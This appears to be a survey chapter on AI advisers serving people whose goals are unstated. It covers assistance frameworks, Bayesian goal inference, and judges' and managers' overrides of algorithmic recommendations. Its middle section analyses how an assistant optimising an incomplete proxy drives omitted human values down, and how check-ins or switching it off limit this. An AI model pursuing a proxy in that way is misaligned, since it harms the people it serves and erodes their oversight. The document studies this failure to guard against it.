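# Joint decision making by people and AI advisers when the person's goals are tacit

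## The shared decision problem and why some goals stay unstated

In joint decision making, a person and an AI assistant both contribute to a choice meant to serve the person. The assistant may suggest options, rule some out, make part of the decision itself, or act and leave the person a veto. Research on the subject comes from human-computer interaction, robotics and machine learning, and much of it faces the same difficulty. The assistant needs to know what the person wants, but the person often cannot say. An architect, for instance, cannot fully describe a good house.

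De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski (2021), in *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of planning a day trip. A visitor to a foreign city has 100 sights to choose from and 12 hours to spend. A computer can easily find a short walking route through any selection of sights. To choose the sights, it needs a score for every possible trip, but the visitor soon gets stuck trying to supply one, unsure how many museums are too many or whether one more would be fine with some shopping in between. The visitor has a *tacit goal*, something a person wants and can act on or recognise but cannot state fully and accurately in advance. The visitor may also have *tacit constraints*, limits they have not mentioned but would enforce if a plan were about to cross them, such as a maximum spend on admission fees.

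### The trip as a decision process

De Peuter and colleagues treat planning as a series of small decisions. The current list of sights is the *state*, and adding or removing a sight is an *action*. A *transition* rule determines which state follows from each action. A *reward function*, known only to the person, scores each step by how well it serves the person's goals.

De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, write the example out as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action:

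E = (S, A, T, R, γ, p₀)

S contains every possible selection of sights, 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. A contains one action per sight, which adds the sight if it is absent and removes it if it is present. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. The number γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards, and p₀ describes the starting state, here an empty trip. Once a trip runs over 12 hours, only removals remain available. The reward is the improvement that a step brings:

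R(s, a, s′; ω) = f(s′; ω) − f(s; ω)

Here f is the value of a whole trip and ω stands for the numbers that describe one traveller's tastes. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the value of the final trip minus the value of the empty trip.

De Peuter and Kaski make f the product of two scores, enjoyment and willingness to pay. To calculate enjoyment, they multiply the minutes at each sight by the share of its topics that interest the traveller (there are 20 topics in all), add up the results and divide by the 720 minutes in the day. Willingness to pay is near 1 for a cheap trip, 0.5 at the traveller's rough cost limit, and falls towards 0 above it.

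Suppose a trip includes 360 minutes of fully interesting visits and costs 130. The traveller considers adding an hour in a museum that costs 10 and covers topics of which half appeal to them. Enjoyment would rise from 0.50 to 0.54. If the traveller's cost limit is 140, with a spread of 10, willingness to pay drops from 0.84 to 0.50. The value of the trip then falls from 0.42 to 0.27, so the reward for adding the museum is −0.15. For a traveller with a limit of 180, the cost hardly matters and the reward is +0.04. The assistant cannot tell these two travellers apart until they do something.

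An AI adviser must serve the person it is advising even when that person's goals are unstated. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) defines assistance as behaviour intended to maximise the user's rewards. The assistant's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of those rewards, given how the person behaves. De Peuter and Kaski let the assistant know everything in E except the reward function, and give it a family of candidate reward functions, one for each value of ω.

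The choice of reward function family matters because it limits which preferences ω can describe. This formula adds up enjoyment, so a fifth museum counts for as much as the first, and no value of ω describes a traveller who gets tired of museums. The formula therefore leaves out the question that opened the example. De Peuter and Kaski point out that the family could in principle contain every possible reward function, but they concede that a suitable family may be difficult to define.

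### Why the goal is missing

The traveller already has some goals that they would recognise at once in a finished plan but cannot put into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) is the classic account of this kind of knowledge: "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps upright without being able to explain how. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, though any description they could give would fit millions of others. The British police therefore had witnesses pick the closest eyes, lips and chin from a slide file of 550 facial features, though even the resulting picture was only one clue among others. Witnesses got further by choosing among pictures than by describing the face, which suggests showing the traveller possible trips instead of asking what makes a good one. Polanyi also held that attending to the parts of a skilled performance spoils it, as when a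 batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. He was writing about skill and perception, so it is a conjecture that a questionnaire about the traveller's criteria would spoil a judgement of taste in the same way.

Other goals are easy to state one at a time, but there are too many to list. In De Peuter and Kaski's version, a traveller could answer twenty yes-or-no questions about topics, name a cost limit and be nearly done. But real preferences about one topic can depend on another, as when a traveller accepts several museums if there is shopping in between. Twenty topics make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. De Peuter and colleagues warn that drawing out a goal of any complexity can take hundreds of questions, and a person facing that many will probably give the main points and stop.

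The person may also not have formed the goal yet. In his 1995 review article *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often construct preferences while answering a question about them. The best-known evidence comes from a study that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. The safe bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. When players had to choose, they split about evenly. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time, and so did 87% of the people who had chosen the safe bet. Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it imprecisely, while people who choose give more weight to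 the odds.

Economists tried hard to eliminate these reversals. They succeeded in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so preferences in well-practised choices may be steadier than the casino figures suggest. A tourist planning one day in a new city gets none of that practice. Slovic concludes that people have no "master list" of preferences to read from when choices are complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in their later edited book of the same title, *The Construction of Preference*, add that the cues people use to construct their preferences may mislead them.

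Goals can also change as the work proceeds. A traveller may really want to spend a morning painting, then see on the map how close the river is and drop the painting. Any record of the earlier wish is then out of date. De Peuter and colleagues regard this as normal in design, where people try out candidate solutions partly to discover what they want. The change may not last, however. Simon et al. (2008) found that preferences that changed during their decision experiments had returned to baseline a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. It is then unclear whether an assistant should serve the preference a person has at the moment of decision or the one that returns afterwards. This question would matter more for a house than for a day trip.

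Simulated users tend to blur these cases. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) includes instructions for a simulated user "who does not fully know what you want", who has soft preferences, hedges its answers and gives one piece of information at a time. The same instructions forbid it to invent anything beyond the information supplied. Its preferences therefore already exist, which makes it closer to a person who is slow to tell than to one who has yet to decide. De Peuter and Kaski's simulated travellers also keep a single ω throughout. Results from such users are evidence about goals that are hard to word or long to list, but much weaker evidence about goals that form or shift during the work.

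### Private information is a separate problem

*Private information* consists of facts that the person can see and the assistant cannot. For example, a traveller outside a museum might read a notice that it has closed for repairs while the assistant goes on recommending it. The traveller can correct this with one sentence, and that sentence would be the same whatever the traveller's tastes. When a goal is tacit, the assistant could know every fact about the city and still not know whether the traveller would welcome a third museum.

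In the notation above, the closure belongs to the states and transitions, and the taste belongs to ω. De Peuter and Kaski assume that the assistant knows the states and transitions, so their model leaves no room for private information about facts such as the closure. Gori and colleagues allow for it by giving each side only a partial observation of a joint state made up of the task, the person and the assistant. They also include the person's goal in that state, along with attributes such as expertise and fatigue. This is convenient because one rule for updating probabilities handles all of them, but it hides a practical difference. A better sensor or a direct question can supply a missing fact, but not a goal that the person has not formed.

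A person's goals and knowledge are also hard to tell apart from behaviour. A traveller who turns down a museum 800 metres away may have no interest in its subject, or may know that it is closed. The traveller may also refuse to consider any addition more than 500 metres from the current route, as roughly half of De Peuter and Kaski's simulated travellers do. They count this habit as a bias, meaning a limitation in how the person decides, and the assistant has to infer it along with the goal.

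### Helping and learning at the same time

With most design tools, a person describes a goal and a solver then works on it alone. The solver needs no further attention, but its result can only be as good as the description. A traveller who cannot put a goal into words will give the solver the wrong one, a traveller with a long list of goals will cut it short, and one who has not decided what they want has no goal to describe. If the goal changes partway through, the solver keeps working on the old one.

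Better ways of eliciting the person's goals do not remove the problem. Methods that ask the person to compare pairs of finished solutions get little information from each answer, and they generally assume that the goal stays fixed. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a demonstration of the task, often assumes that people can demonstrate exactly what they want, but a traveller who could demonstrate the ideal trip would need little help planning it. De Peuter and Kaski add that an assistant that learns the person's goals before it starts solving the problem cannot focus its learning on what it needs to know to solve it. For example, it may ask about the traveller's interest in ships when the city has no maritime museum.

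De Peuter and colleagues propose to merge the two stages, in a framework they call AI-assisted design. In the day trip it works like this:

1. The assistant recommends one change, say adding the Eiffel Tower, and shows the trip that would result, with its length and cost.
2. The traveller accepts the change or makes a different one, say adding the Louvre.
3. The assistant treats that choice as evidence and updates its *posterior*, its probabilities over the traveller's possible goals and habits of reasoning.
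4. It plans the next recommendation from the updated posterior and the new trip.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on a *user model*, which describes how a person's goals, beliefs and limitations produce their choices. The assistant uses it to treat the traveller's choices as evidence about their goal and to predict how they would respond to a recommendation. When planning, the assistant considers both how much a recommendation would improve the trip now and how much the response would reveal for later. It can also ask questions. De Peuter and colleagues note that a plain question about how much the traveller is willing to spend can be very informative and easy to answer, so where part of a goal is easy to state, the assistant may as well ask.

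The main advantage is that mistakes about the goal show up early and do little harm, because the traveller can ignore a bad recommendation and carry on. Seeing real alternatives also helps the traveller form a goal as well as express one. The weak point is the user model. De Peuter and colleagues admit that an accurate and comprehensive model of a designer's thinking cannot be built, but argue that a rough one can still be useful. They support this with a simulation in which assisted travellers reached better trips sooner, but the assistant knew the set of user models from which the travellers were drawn. Changing goals are also a difficulty. As long as the mathematics treats ω as constant, a choice from the first few minutes counts as evidence of what the traveller wants now, just as a recent one does, even if the traveller's goal has since changed.

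### Who settles what

In this framework the traveller makes every change to the selection. Gori and colleagues precisely define some of the other ways to share control. *Delegation* occurs when there is some change to the task that either side could make, and *augmentation* when the assistant can bring the task into a state that the person cannot reach. In *modulation*, the person's actions affect the task only through the assistant, as hand movements reach a cursor only through the software that translates them. *Adaptation* means that the assistant's policy changes in response to past interactions. Gori and colleagues do not claim that these definitions are correct or universal, and the day-trip assistant illustrates the need for some caution. It counts as adaptive if its posterior is part of its policy, but not if the posterior is a state that a constant policy takes as input.

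Pure advice involves no delegation, since the assistant cannot alter the trip. The assistant has more power when it restricts the person's options. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system in which an AI agent selects a subset of the available actions and the person picks from it. None of the four terms quite fits this, and Gori and colleagues acknowledge that their model keeps each side's set of actions fixed. A decision can also be divided into parts, as in *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents* (Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues, 2024), where the person and the assistant each control one of two variables. Direct action with override, in which the assistant acts and the person can stop or replace what it does, is full delegation. De Peuter and colleagues are wary of giving an assistant that much autonomy, because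 the person then has to watch it closely to catch its mistakes.

| Arrangement | The assistant settles | The person settles | In the day trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | What to suggest | Every change | The assistant suggests a gallery; the traveller adds a market instead |
| Restricted option set | Which options stay open | Which open option to take | The assistant leaves five sights open; the traveller picks one |
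| Divided decision | Its own part | The remaining part | The traveller picks the sights; the assistant puts them in order |
| Direct action with override | Each change, unless the person steps in | When to stop or reverse a change | The assistant adds a gallery; the traveller may strike it out |

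## What goes wrong when an assistant optimises an incomplete goal

Suppose the traveller from the day trip asks for as much museum time as possible and forgets to mention that they also like to wander. At first the omission does no harm, because the day has spare hours. Once those run out, the assistant can add museum time only by reducing the time for wandering, which its objective does not penalise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when such an assistant leaves the person worse off than before it started.

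Lawyers and economists see a similar problem in contracts, which have gaps because drafting is costly, people make mistakes and some terms are hard to enforce. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that designers of AI systems face a parallel problem when they translate their intentions into reward functions.

### A model of competing wishes

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes that together cover everything the person values. The person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. A state is possible if it satisfies the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

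The person can change the world only through the assistant, and gives it a *proxy*, an objective that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). The assistant then changes the state continuously to increase the proxy, which either reaches its highest possible value or rises without limit. The person knows nothing else about how the assistant will behave.

The first result is that if the state settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the assistant could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been final.

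Suppose the traveller spends a hours in museums and b hours wandering, with at most 10 hours in total. The true value of the day is √a + √b, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. The plan starts with three hours of each and four hours unused. The assistant's proxy includes only the museum hours, a.

| Plan | Museums (a) | Wandering (b) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3.46 |
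| Spare hours used up | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| Two hours taken from wandering | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Best possible plan | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

The proxy improves at every step the assistant takes, while the true value rises and then falls. The true value begins to fall as soon as the assistant starts cutting the time for wandering, but the plan stays better than the original until only about six minutes of wandering are left. A traveller who compares each plan with the original will therefore object very late.

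The final loss in this example is small because wandering time cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers losses of any size. It assumes that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, however low, the person is guaranteed to end up below it if the minimum value of at least one missing attribute is low enough. Without that assumption, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

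The final value can depend heavily on the floor for b. Suppose the true value is instead −e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ, the total is still 10, and b can go negative, as a bank balance can. The start at a = b = 3 is worth about −0.1. With a floor of −5, the assistant ends at a = 15 and b = −5, where the value is about −148. With a floor of −10, it ends at a = 20 and b = −10, where the value is about −22,000.

Choosing a better proxy may not help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the best state for the designer has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the recommender maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, those two end at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1.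 In their simulation, the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and every possible pair of proxy attributes eventually leaves the designer worse off than at the start.

These results apply to an assistant that pursues one fixed objective to the end. An assistant that stopped when the spare hours ran out would have helped the traveller. The harm also arises only when attributes compete for resources, so leaving out a wish that uses none of those resources would not matter.

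### Stopping in time

One remedy is to forbid the assistant from changing anything the proxy leaves out. The assistant then uses the four spare hours and stops at a = 7 and b = 3, with a value of 4.38. Any gain in the proxy is now a gain for the person, provided the proxy assigns its attributes the same value as the person does. This remedy is hard to apply because someone has to know what to hold constant when nobody has listed it. Existing methods try to limit changes to the world as a whole, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard to do robustly.

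They also consider regular check-ins, at which the person sees what has happened so far and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the assistant off. Check-ins alone guarantee very little, because in the worst case the assistant destroys much of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy before the person can react. Against such an assistant, the policy with the best guaranteed outcome is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

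To get a better guarantee, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the assistant is *efficient*, meaning that it does not waste resources and takes from a missing attribute only to improve the proxy. The person should then put into the proxy whatever they currently care about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by the *sensitivity* of each attribute:

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

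Sensitivity is the extra utility from a little more of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses. At a = 7 and b = 3, an hour of museums has a sensitivity of 1/(2√7), or 0.19, and an hour of wandering has a sensitivity of 1/(2√3), or 0.29. The traveller should now ask for more wandering. If the assistant moves one hour from museums to wandering between check-ins, the plan goes to 6 hours of museums and 4 of wandering, and then to 5 of each, where the sensitivities are equal and the value is at its maximum.

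The guarantee holds only if the assistant changes the plan little between check-ins. If it moved four hours from museums to wandering before the next check-in, the plan would have three hours of museums and seven of wandering, worth 4.38 again. Moving seven hours would remove the museums altogether and bring the value back to 3.16.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but it needs the demanding assumptions of both. At each check-in, the proxy contains the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the assistant holds the rest constant.

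A person whose goals are tacit may struggle at check-ins, because each time they have to know which attributes matter most at that moment and state correctly how they value them. They do not have to list everything they value in advance, which helps when the list is long. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences and the limits of human rationality to later work, so the model does not cover a traveller who has not decided whether they like wandering.

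### Overrides in shops and courts

People already correct for tools' incomplete objectives by changing what the tools recommend. For example, an automated replenishment system recommends how much of each product a supermarket should order to keep costs down. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) compared such recommendations with orders, deliveries and sales for 19,417 product and shop combinations across five shops of one chain. Store managers consistently moved recommended orders from busy days to quieter ones. Van Donselaar and colleagues attribute these changes to the work of handling goods in the shop and the extra sales that better-stocked shelves could bring, both of which the system left out.

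In July 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score to predict whether people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences would be convicted of a new felony within three years. The score came with a recommendation to divert the lowest-risk defendants from prison or jail, for instance to probation, but judges could ignore it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) used state sentencing records from before and after the change to study how judges responded.

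The score influenced sentences. Defendants who just missed a recommendation for diversion were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those who just received one, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Yet judges followed the recommendation to divert in only 44% of cases. Age partly explains why they often didn't. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the 9 points added by five or more earlier incarcerations as an adult. But judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and sentence under the ordinary guidelines.

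Stevenson and Doleac connect this with a long tradition in which courts treat the young as less culpable. The score measured only the risk of reoffending, so it was left to judges to take youth into account as a reason for leniency. After the score was introduced, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for defendants under 23 relative to older ones. In a simulation in which judges always followed the score, it rose by 15 points. Judges' overrides therefore spared young defendants much of the increase. The state had hoped to reduce incarceration and reoffending, but overall incarceration did not fall and there was no robust evidence that reoffending did.

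This result bears on earlier research on bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Stevenson and Doleac cite a 2018 policy simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, which replaced judges' choices with those of a prediction algorithm and suggested that crime could fall by up to 24% without jailing more people. This does not necessarily mean that judges predict badly, because they may be pursuing something besides the outcome the algorithm predicts, an objection known as *omitted payoffs*. If so, part of the apparent gain comes from sacrificing a goal the simulation does not count.

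Researchers can answer the objection for a particular goal by including that goal in the simulation. The same research suggested that an algorithm could lower racial disparities as well as crime, so a concern for racial equality would not explain the whole gap. But this works only for goals someone has thought to include. Stevenson and Doleac expect the reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions too, and conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how often judges make mistakes.

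These cases are good evidence that the tools left out some goals, but much weaker evidence that those goals were tacit. Virginia's judges could presumably have told the score's designers that they are lenient with young defendants, and a store manager can easily explain that staff are short of time on busy days.

### What an override can show

A traveller who removes a museum from the plan may have a goal the assistant doesn't know about, or may have information the assistant lacks, such as that the museum is closed. The traveller may also have confused the museum with another one. An assistant that learned from this error as if it were a preference would repeat it.

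Measuring the outcome the tool was designed to improve helps somewhat in working out why people override it. Overrides based on good private information should improve that outcome. Errors usually make it worse, but so does pursuing another goal, because the person gives up some of the measured outcome to get something else. For example, the record looks the same whether a judge diverts a high-risk 20-year-old out of mercy or because the judge misjudged the risk.

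Stevenson and Doleac tested for private information by building a second risk score with a different statistical method. If judges departed from the official score because they knew more about a defendant's risk, the second score might have predicted when they did so, but it did not. The test could not detect what a judge learned from a defendant's manner in court, because the second score, like the official one, used recorded facts such as age, offence and criminal history. To separate mercy from error, Stevenson and Doleac rely on the pattern of the departures and on legal tradition. Judges were also more lenient with women and with the unemployed, which fits mercy but does not prove it. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac call the departures "suggestive of alternative objectives", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

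Supermarkets provide a clearer case of error. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines managers who order less than the system proposes after a product has sold out, even though a sell-out suggests that the shop had too little. The proposed explanation is *censorship bias*, in which managers mistake low sales for low demand because the sales figures omit customers who found the shelf empty. The study finds that the bias harms performance, but poor performance alone would not rule out a hidden goal, such as saving staff time. The timing is better evidence of error, because an empty shelf gives a manager no obvious new reason to save work on that product. Van Donselaar and colleagues had more difficulty identifying managers' reasons. They recognised that managers might depart from the system because their incentives differed or because they thought it performed badly, but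 orders alone do not show which reason applied.

Another approach, published by the economist Ashesh Rambachan in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024, tests for error directly. The researcher first decides which facts may affect the judge's goals, such as the defendant's age and the seriousness of the charge. The researcher assumes that all other facts matter only for predicting what the defendant will do. The researcher then checks whether any goals of this kind, combined with any private information, could have produced the judge's decisions. If none could, the judge has made systematic prediction errors. This conclusion depends on the researcher's initial choice of facts. If the researcher decided that unemployment could not affect a judge's goals, and the judge was in fact lenient with the unemployed, the test could classify that deliberate leniency as a prediction error.

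Even a genuine goal may not be one that the assistant should adopt. A judge may want to avoid blame, for example, and the public may not share that goal. Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, which could lengthen the recommended sentence but not shorten it. After its introduction, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from blame, because they could point to it if a defendant they had treated leniently offended again. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a similar effect among bail judges, using a natural experiment in which only some cases came with a recommendation. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%, which Albright also attributes to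 judges being less exposed to blame. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines judges' related concern that a score which misrepresents risk could undermine their own legitimacy.

Among defendants whom the Virginia score did not recommend for diversion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences. An assistant that treated every regular departure from the score's recommendations as a goal would learn this racial disparity along with leniency towards the young.

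It may also be unclear whose goal an override reflects. In Virginia, for example, most felony convictions follow guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence before a judge approves it. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people working in pretrial services and courts, visited eight jurisdictions, and notes that pretrial officers can also override risk scores. Some choices reflect no settled goal. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Inversion Problem* that people click mindlessly, and that a radiologist's diagnosis in the moment can differ from their considered judgement.

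A stated reason would settle many of these cases, but tools often do not collect one. Virginia judges must justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. But for a low-risk defendant, both diversion and the ordinary sentence fall within the guidelines, so a judge who ignores a recommendation to divert does not have to explain why.

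## Inferring goals and constraints from a person's choices

When a traveller removes a museum from the plan without giving a reason, the assistant can work out which goals would have made that choice likely. It starts with a set of possible reward functions and a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to them before seeing any choices. A choice rule gives the probability of each choice under each reward function. After the assistant observes a choice, it uses these probabilities and Bayes' rule to update the prior, and the updated probabilities are called the *posterior*.

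### One choice, step by step

Most methods use the *noisy choice rule*, under which people choose better options more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

C is the set of options, r(c) is the value of option c under the reward function r, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they become almost certain to choose the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that the person's choices are on average close to the best, and otherwise assuming as little as possible about the person (maximum entropy).

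Suppose a traveller is either a museum lover, who values a museum at 2 and a park at 0, or thrifty, and values the museum at 0 and the park at 1. With β = 1, the rule gives these chances:

| Traveller | Chooses the museum | Chooses the park |
|---|---|---|
| Museum lover | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Thrifty | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The prior is even, and the traveller chooses the museum. The posterior is then

P(museum lover | museum) = (0.50 × 0.88) / (0.50 × 0.88 + 0.50 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77

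If the traveller chose a second museum, the probability that they are a museum lover would rise to 0.91. If they had chosen the park first, it would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.14. Choosing the park is stronger evidence than choosing the museum because a museum lover gives up 2 by going to the park, while a thrifty traveller gives up only 1 by going to the museum and so makes that mistake more often.

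The size of this update depends heavily on β, which measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 3, one museum visit would move the probability to 0.95, but with β = 0.1 only to 0.54. An assistant that overestimates how reliably people choose will therefore be too confident in what it infers from their choices.

Real problems have too many candidate goals to list in a table. De Peuter and colleagues instead keep a weighted sample of candidate goals and user models in their day-trip simulation, and update the weights after each choice.

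### When a blind spot looks like a preference

Now suppose the museum is far away, and some museum lovers never consider distant museums. They would enjoy this one as much as anyone, but they always go to the park. Suppose also that half of all travellers are thrifty, a quarter are ordinary museum lovers, and a quarter are museum lovers who never consider distant museums. The prior probability that a traveller loves museums is still 0.50.

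If the traveller chooses the park, that probability now falls only to 0.43, compared with 0.14 before. The choice is now almost uninformative about the goal, because two very different travellers would both be likely to make it.

Watching the traveller repeat the same choice does not help much and can mislead the assistant. The probability that the traveller loves museums is 0.56 after three visits to the park and 0.92 after ten, because a thrifty traveller with β = 1 would probably have gone to the museum at least once by then, whereas a museum lover who never considers the museum cannot choose it. The assistant's conclusion therefore depends entirely on an assumption about how often thrifty people act against their preferences.

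A choice between a museum and a park that are both close by is more useful. If the traveller picks the park over the distant museum once and then picks the nearby museum, the probability that they love museums rises to 0.71. De Peuter and colleagues rely on this kind of evidence to argue that an assistant can distinguish a person's goals from their limitations, provided that its user model captures the limitations correctly.

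### Why behaviour alone is not enough

In the example the assistant knew exactly what form the blind spot might take. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without some knowledge of this kind the problem has no unique solution. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the behaviour π, where

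p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so further observation cannot help. They prove that for every behaviour and every reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward. For example, a traveller who always goes to the park may like parks and choose well, hate parks and always pick the worst option, or want nothing in particular and go to parks regardless.

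An observer cannot solve this problem by preferring the simplest explanation, and most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper explains why. They measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a goal and a planner, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits the behaviour must generate it, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd pairs are close to this minimum because they consist of little more than the behaviour plus a line or two of code. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length. The sensible account of a person is therefore about as simple as one in which the person has the opposite goal and acts against it.

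Armstrong and Mindermann argue for, but do not prove, their conjecture that sensible accounts of a person's choices are probably longer than the absurd ones, because sensible accounts have to include how strong each bias is. For example, an irrelevant number can sway what people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Two older kinds of ambiguity are less serious than uncertainty about a person's biases. The first is harmless because doubling every value, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best choice unchanged. The second disappears once the observer has watched an optimal person in enough different environments, but uncertainty about biases may remain. Without any assumptions about the planner, any policy the assistant follows will, under some reward function, fall short by at least half as much as the worst possible policy.

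Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. The noisy choice rule already makes one such assumption by requiring β to be positive. Only the product of β and the values affects the probabilities, so without this requirement we couldn't distinguish the museum lover from a traveller with β = −1 who values the museum at −2. Other researchers assume particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with the preferences.

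Such assumptions make inference possible, but a wrong one can lead to high confidence in a false conclusion. If the assistant had not accounted for the blind spot, three visits to the park would have reduced its estimate of the probability that the traveller loves museums to 0.004. For the traveller who never considers distant museums, that estimate is seriously wrong, and each further visit to the park would lower it more.

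People often agree when they judge each other's goals and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share some normative assumptions, which an AI assistant might use. But they cite evidence that these judgements differ between cultures and that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

### What different kinds of choice reveal

Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of behaviour as choices from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. For example, a person who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do.

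They illustrate the differences with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug. The candidate reward functions differ in how they weight going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. If we assume for simplicity that the person never errs, each choice rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better.

In a *preference comparison*, the person sees two routes and picks one. Picking the route that avoids the rug rules out every reward function that favours walking on it. The choice gives no information about the goal, because both routes end at the same place. Comparisons are easy to answer, and the assistant knows which options the person had.

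Inverse reinforcement learning treats a demonstrated route as a choice from all possible routes. The first methods searched for a reward function under which the demonstration scored above the alternatives by the widest margin, and later methods mostly adopted some form of the noisy choice rule. In the rug example, a demonstration reveals more than the comparison does, because it shows both that the person wants to reach the goal, since some possible routes don't go there, and that they don't want the rug dirty.

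The person may never have considered all those routes. The traveller with the blind spot, for example, chooses from a smaller set of options than the assistant assumes. Jeon and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong set of options can lead to worse inferences.

A person who edits a plan shows, without being asked, that they prefer the new version to the old one. If a traveller replaces the Eiffel Tower with the Louvre, the assistant could also infer that they prefer the Louvre to every other replacement, but only if they thought of the others. A rejection reveals less, since it doesn't offer a better plan. The type of response can also be evidence. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it may believe that no small correction would have been enough.

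Since every response depends on the same reward function, the assistant can multiply the responses' probabilities and learn from all of them at once. Jeon and colleagues also used the choice rule to calculate which kind of feedback would reveal most at each stage. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best at first and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. But a traveller who cannot yet demonstrate a good trip may have to start with comparisons or edits.

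### Telling a limit from a dislike

A rejected plan may have crossed a limit or may just have been unattractive. Choices reveal most about a limit when a plan comes close to it. Suppose a traveller's cost limit is equally likely to be around 140 or around 180, with a spread of 10 in either case, and the probability that they accept a trip is the probability that their limit is above its cost. If they accept a trip that costs 100, the probabilities stay at 0.50 each, because they would accept it with either limit. If they reject one that costs 160, the probability of the lower limit rises to 0.98. This assumes that cost was the only possible objection. If the trip also included a dull gallery, the rejection would be much weaker evidence about the cost limit.

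It is also hard to tell whether a limit is absolute. One traveller might refuse every trip over 140. Another might only dislike such trips, valuing each at 3 less than staying at home, and with β = 1 would accept about one in twenty. Seeing 48 refusals in a row would raise the odds of a strict limit over a dislike only about tenfold, though a single acceptance would rule out the strict limit. This uncertainty matters less for an assistant that only makes suggestions than for one that books the tickets.

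Demonstrations have a similar weakness. A person who walks around a rug may have an absolute rule against stepping on it or may slightly prefer the floor. An observer can distinguish the two only when the detour takes considerable time or effort.

### The state in which things were left

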